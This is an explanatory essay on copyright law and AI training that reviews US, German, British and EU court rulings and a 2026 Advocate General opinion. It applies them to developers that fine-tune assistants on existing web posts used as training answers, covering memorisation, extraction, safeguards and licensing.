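
Using existing text as training answers counts as copying for training. The developer copies a post when it downloads the page, again when it makes the training pair, and again during training. If another model rewrites the post first, the new version may also be an adaptation, which authors have the right to control.

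No court seems to have ruled specifically on this practice. The main decisions concern training in general, or pretraining on books and news. The practice comes up in the *New York Times* litigation only in OpenAI's denial that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on an archive of the newspaper.

### American rulings on training

The main US defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the new use, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the copied work a new purpose or character.

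In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. For the ruling, he assumed that the models had memorised the books closely enough to recite them. But the authors did not allege that any infringing passage had reached a user, and Anthropic had software in place to filter out such passages. Alsup wrote that infringing output would have made it a different case.

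Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books. Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. But it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library, and he held that fair use did not cover those. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors over the Llama models. Prompts designed to make Llama recite the authors' books had produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that Llama harmed the authors by reproducing their work.

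Chhabria took market dilution more seriously. This is the harm a model can do by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copies a sentence. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing writers.

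Neither judge held that fair use protects a model that recites its training text to users. The evidence also depended on who was suing. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff in *Kadrey*.

#### Legal summaries turned into questions

The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reached the opposite result. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. The start-up Ross Intelligence was building a rival search engine. A contractor for Ross had lawyers write questions from the headnotes and match each question with good and bad answers taken from court decisions. Ross trained its search engine on about 25,000 of these sets.

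In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a product that competed with Westlaw. Bibas counted it in Ross's favour that its search engine never showed users a headnote when he considered how much of the work Ross had taken, but he gave more weight to the purpose of the use and the harm to the market.

Ross then appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. According to PayAuthors, the court has since ruled, and OpenAI argues that its own training is distinguishable from Ross's. The ruling presumably went against Ross, at least in part, because OpenAI would have little reason to make that argument if Ross had won. The ruling does not bind the New York court hearing OpenAI's case.

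*Ross* is the closest of these cases to training on found text as answers, because people turned existing writing into pairs of questions and answers. But the protected text was in the questions, and the answers came from court decisions, which have no copyright in the United States. Ross's system also only found documents and didn't write text. An assistant trained on Calder's post learns to write the protected text, which seems harder for a developer to defend.

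#### The Copyright Office on safeguards

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, released a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The Office thought copying whole works should count less heavily against a developer that has effectively limited its model's ability to output protected text from the training data. It was more doubtful about fetching pages, particularly to produce news summaries that readers might use instead of the original articles.

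The report does not bind courts, but it is consistent with Alsup's reliance on Anthropic's software a month later. The Office's approach would favour a developer that has tested its safeguards. An exact-match filter might not count as effective, because copied text can pass through it with only a few words changed.

### The publishers' case against OpenAI

In New York, the news publishers have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, only on the issue of training. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for summary judgment in their own favour, and on 23 October 2026 each side filed objections to the other's request.

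PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' brief. They argue that OpenAI copied whole articles to deliver news to readers, which is the purpose the articles already served. They say this applies both to training and to fetching articles to answer from.

The publishers rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Under that decision, anyone whose copy serves much the same purpose as the original needs a good justification for copying that work. The publishers say the companies have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise. They also argue that the companies must disprove harm to the market, and that leaving an article open on the web does not give others permission to copy it.

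OpenAI replies that the publishers confuse pretraining with ChatGPT's separate browsing feature, which lets it discuss current news. The company describes pretraining as transformative and cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It says it used pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that follows websites' instructions to crawlers, filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, and bypassed no paywalls. It also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles, and says its expert found few verbatim copies in the ChatGPT conversations.

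The distinction between pretraining and browsing is sound for breaking news, because pretraining that ended months earlier cannot have included it. The distinction helps OpenAI less with recipes, product reviews and investigations that stay useful for years, because a model may be able to supply their contents without browsing.

The US government has sided with OpenAI on training, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability for infringement, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The government is not a party to the case, and the judge does not have to follow its view. Its position is more favourable to developers than the Copyright Office's report of the previous year.

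On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use, including the government's. Several include arguments against the idea of market dilution. The trade group CCIA argues in its excerpt that developers analyse works in training instead of consuming or distributing them. Rijo notes that OpenAI mentioned no brief filed for the publishers in its selection and left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation.

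The day before, the foundation had asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The court had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026.

### How the American arguments apply to found answers

The publishers' argument about purpose would be stronger against found answers than against pretraining. In pretraining, Calder's post is one of billions of documents from which a model learns how language works. When the post is used as a found answer, the developer selects it because it answers a question well and trains the model to give it in reply to that question. The assistant then uses the post for the same purpose Calder wrote it for, which was to tell people how to store bread.

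The developer could respond that its real purpose is to teach the model to answer questions of every kind. There is some evidence for this. Li and colleagues' web answers helped improve a model's replies to general prompts, so the model learned more than the contents of particular pages. A judge who accepted this argument would probably treat fine-tuning much like the training in *Bartz*.

Justifying the use of a particular post could be harder. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, answers that a model drafted without seeing the web page worked nearly as well as answers it had improved with the page. A court that agreed with the publishers about *Warhol* might ask why the developer copied people's answers at all. A developer training a model to write long fiction would have a better reason to copy, since human texts have a clear advantage there. But fiction is the kind of writing that copyright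 protects most strongly.

Judges disagree about whether the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their work for training count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them, reasoning that authors are not entitled to that market. Bibas counted a potential market for training data. The disagreement matters a lot for found answers, because developers already pay people to write answers and OpenAI has a deal with Stack Overflow. A forum could therefore show lost income more easily than a novelist can show market dilution. Calder would have more trouble showing lost income, since nobody was likely to negotiate with her over one post.

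### Memorised lyrics in Munich and pictures in London

Two European courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether a trained model can itself be a copy of a work. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had printed in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and were therefore copies of them.

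OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns learned from all their training data and store no particular text. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist in the model only as numbers that determine probabilities. People could use the model to make the lyrics readable again, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

German law includes the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. In the court's view, the exception covers copies a developer makes to analyse texts, but not a lasting copy inside the model, because storing a whole lyric is not analysis. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for what they ask ChatGPT to print, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, while the users had written only short, simple prompts.

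Guadamuz (2025), a legal scholar, wrote that the decision looked on the surface like a clear defeat for OpenAI, since the court had found infringement in the model itself. On 4 November, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had happened in Britain, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

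Getty still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain when it made the model available there. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed the Munich court specific lyrics that the model had output. Getty argued only that developers had made infringing copies to train Stable Diffusion, not that the model contained its pictures. A British court that saw a model reproduce most of a novel might therefore reach a different result without disagreeing with Smith.

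The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, and in December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. Higher courts may therefore have to settle the question in each country.

If a developer trains a model on found answers, the Munich court's reasoning would apply only to the answers the model memorised. A model that learned only general patterns from Calder's post would not be a copy of it. The reasoning would apply equally to a novel memorised in pretraining, even if the developer had bought the model from another company and never handled the book.

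### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule on generative AI, but is considering *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind Gemini, and reproduced them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about answers.

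Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates general are independent advisers who propose an answer before the judges deliberate. The judges often follow them but do not have to.

The case is narrower than it sounds because Like Company relies on a special EU right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). That right would not protect Calder's forum post, though she would have ordinary copyright in her wording. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had criticised the Budapest court for confusing the two kinds of right, and for confusing chatbots with language models and search engines.

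#### Training and the trained model

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right covers only "online use", which in his view does not include training. He discusses the questions anyway, but warns that he sometimes gives only a provisional view on such hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases.

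He treats training as an act that involves copying, as the article *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) had suggested it might be. But he concludes that the mining exception generally permits it. The exception has two main conditions, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out:

- **Lawful access.** Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers.
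- **No opt-out.** Rightholders can refuse permission, and for online material they must do so in a form that machines can read. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, and thinks that a refusal in a site's terms of use might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

Under the EU exception, a rightholder who says nothing has in effect allowed the mining. The publishers in New York argue nearly the reverse, that authors do not have to opt out.

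The exception might still not cover every training answer. EU law defines text and data mining as automated analysis that aims to generate information, and Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* stresses that the exception applies only to copies made for that purpose. An author could argue that a developer who trains a model to reply with a whole post wants the post itself, not information about it. The developer could answer that training calculates how to change the model's parameters, which is a form of analysis whichever text it uses. Szpunar's general conclusion favours the developer, but neither he nor the Munich court had to consider this use.

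Szpunar also discusses the trained model separately from the copies developers make during training. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), mentions no conclusion on whether a model that has memorised a text is a copy of it. Developers therefore cannot assume that his favourable view of training would protect them from a claim like GEMA's.

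At the hearing, Szpunar seemed to question whether training and output are separate acts, and TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* criticised this as a serious problem. In the opinion, however, he treats them as separate.

#### Answers from fetched pages

Szpunar advises the Court to focus on Gemini's answers. He considers it an online use when Gemini fetches an article to answer a question, so the publishers' right can apply. The right protects the way an article expresses the news but not the facts in it.

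According to the CJEU press release, he thinks that a chatbot can infringe a publisher's right to control copying if it reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that the user no longer needs to read the original. If such answers appear systematically, the provider also infringes the publisher's right to decide who makes the article available to the public.

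Under Szpunar's test, the provider is responsible if this kind of reuse is inherent in its business, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Like the Copyright Office, he therefore makes the quality of a developer's safeguards part of the legal test. Cornelißen notes that Szpunar does not say which measures would be adequate, and suggests limits on the length of copied passages and an automatic comparison with the original.

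A search for exact matches would not satisfy the test, because Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks a paraphrase can infringe too. A paraphrase that follows Calder's bread advice sentence by sentence could be recognisable, but it is hard to see how a court would separate her expression from the order in which anyone would explain the steps.

Like Company's own example does not seem to show infringement. An unknown user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the environment, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the answer probably did not infringe. The invented details might have harmed the publisher more than any copying, but its right does not cover that kind of harm.

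Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this, partly because a publisher that blocks Google's crawlers may also disappear from Google's search results.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with Szpunar's claim elsewhere in the opinion that publishers are in a strong position to bargain with chatbot providers. If a publisher loses readers by blocking, it cannot easily refuse, while the provider can use another publisher's article. Of the 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, Schrepel found that 18 cite no source. The criticism weakens the case that the legal test for answers would leave publishers able to negotiate a fair price, but it does not affect the test itself.

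Szpunar's warning about provisional views applies to the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical. His views on fetched pages and chatbot answers are advice on the actual dispute. The Court has only begun to deliberate, so none of the opinion is law yet.

### Whether extraction undermines fair use

US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, even if they need a machine. Authors can argue that a model fits this definition if someone can extract a novel from it, and that a company that gives the model away is distributing the novel. Such extraction also makes it harder for the developer to claim that it only analysed the novel to learn about language.

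Developers reply that extracting text on purpose is not ordinary use of an assistant. OpenAI has argued since 2024 that the *Times* obtained its examples of recited articles by manipulating ChatGPT.

The reply is convincing about market harm when extracting a passage takes many attempts. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent, a passage that comes out once in 100,000 attempts costs about $100, and anyone who wanted it would buy the book. A passage that comes out once in three attempts costs almost nothing.

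How hard it is to extract a text matters less to whether the model is a copy, since a book in a locked safe is still a copy. But a copy can be fair use. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models could recite the authors' books and still ruled in Anthropic's favour. On his reasoning, proof of extraction would not defeat a fair use defence unless infringing text also reached users. Under the Munich court's approach, the memorised copy can itself infringe, so evidence of extraction is more damaging in Germany.

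The limit of ordinary use is also sometimes unclear. The Munich case involved simple requests for song lyrics, and two of the four commercial assistants in the 2025 tests continued a *Harry Potter* book when asked.

The reply is weaker still for companies that release their models' parameters. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can filter out long matches with existing text and look for people trying to extract it. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the filter or train the model further. The same memorised novel is therefore a greater legal risk in an open-weight model than in one behind a well-tested filter.

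A single recited passage is poor evidence for either side. A court would learn more from the simplest prompt that produces the text, the number of attempts it takes, the length of the copy and the effect of the developer's filters. For found answers, the simplest prompt is the training question. If a user asks "Why does my sourdough go stale so quickly?" and gets Calder's whole post, the developer cannot claim that the user deliberately extracted it, because the developer trained the model to give that answer to that question.

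### Licensed, openly licensed and unlicensed documents

A licence from the owner is the safest basis for using found text, but the developer has to check what the licence permits. Permission to "train AI models" may not cover showing users long passages or releasing a model that has memorised them. The developer should also check that the seller has the rights it is selling. A forum, for example, can license only what its terms of use allow. A licence for the training answers does not protect the developer from a claim by the owner of a novel that the model memorised in pretraining.

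Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, someone who breaks the conditions loses permission automatically, but regains it if they correct the problem within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that needs the licence would benefit from a record that lets it add a missing credit quickly. Some Creative Commons licences also forbid commercial use. A forum member can license only their own writing, so the licence notice on the page does not cover a newspaper article they pasted in.

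For unlicensed documents in the United States, a developer has to rely on fair use. After *Bartz*, it has good reason to avoid pirated copies and to stop recited text from reaching users. Using a page only to suggest a question, or rewriting the answer thoroughly, would reduce the chance that users see protected wording, but the developer would still need a defence for copying the page. The likely damages vary widely because owners can claim up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, but only if they registered the work in time. Hardly anyone registers a forum post, while book and news publishers are much more likely to register their work.

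In the EU, the developer should confirm that, when the software copied the page, it had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. It should save the robots.txt file and the terms of use from that date, because either may change. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a shared robots.txt signal against training. This would make opt-outs easier to check, but the signal does not cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

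The exception allows developers to keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. This conflicts with the advice to keep each original passage to test for copying and give credit. A developer could argue that the tests are part of the mining, or could instead keep the page's address and hashes of short runs of words, which let software detect exact copying without storing readable text. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial assistant there generally needs permission.

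The Munich ruling is a good reason to test for memorised answers before offering a model in Germany, even if the training was lawful. Borkar and colleagues measured a low rate of memorisation for web pages, so there may be few enough memorised answers for a developer to license, rewrite or remove them.
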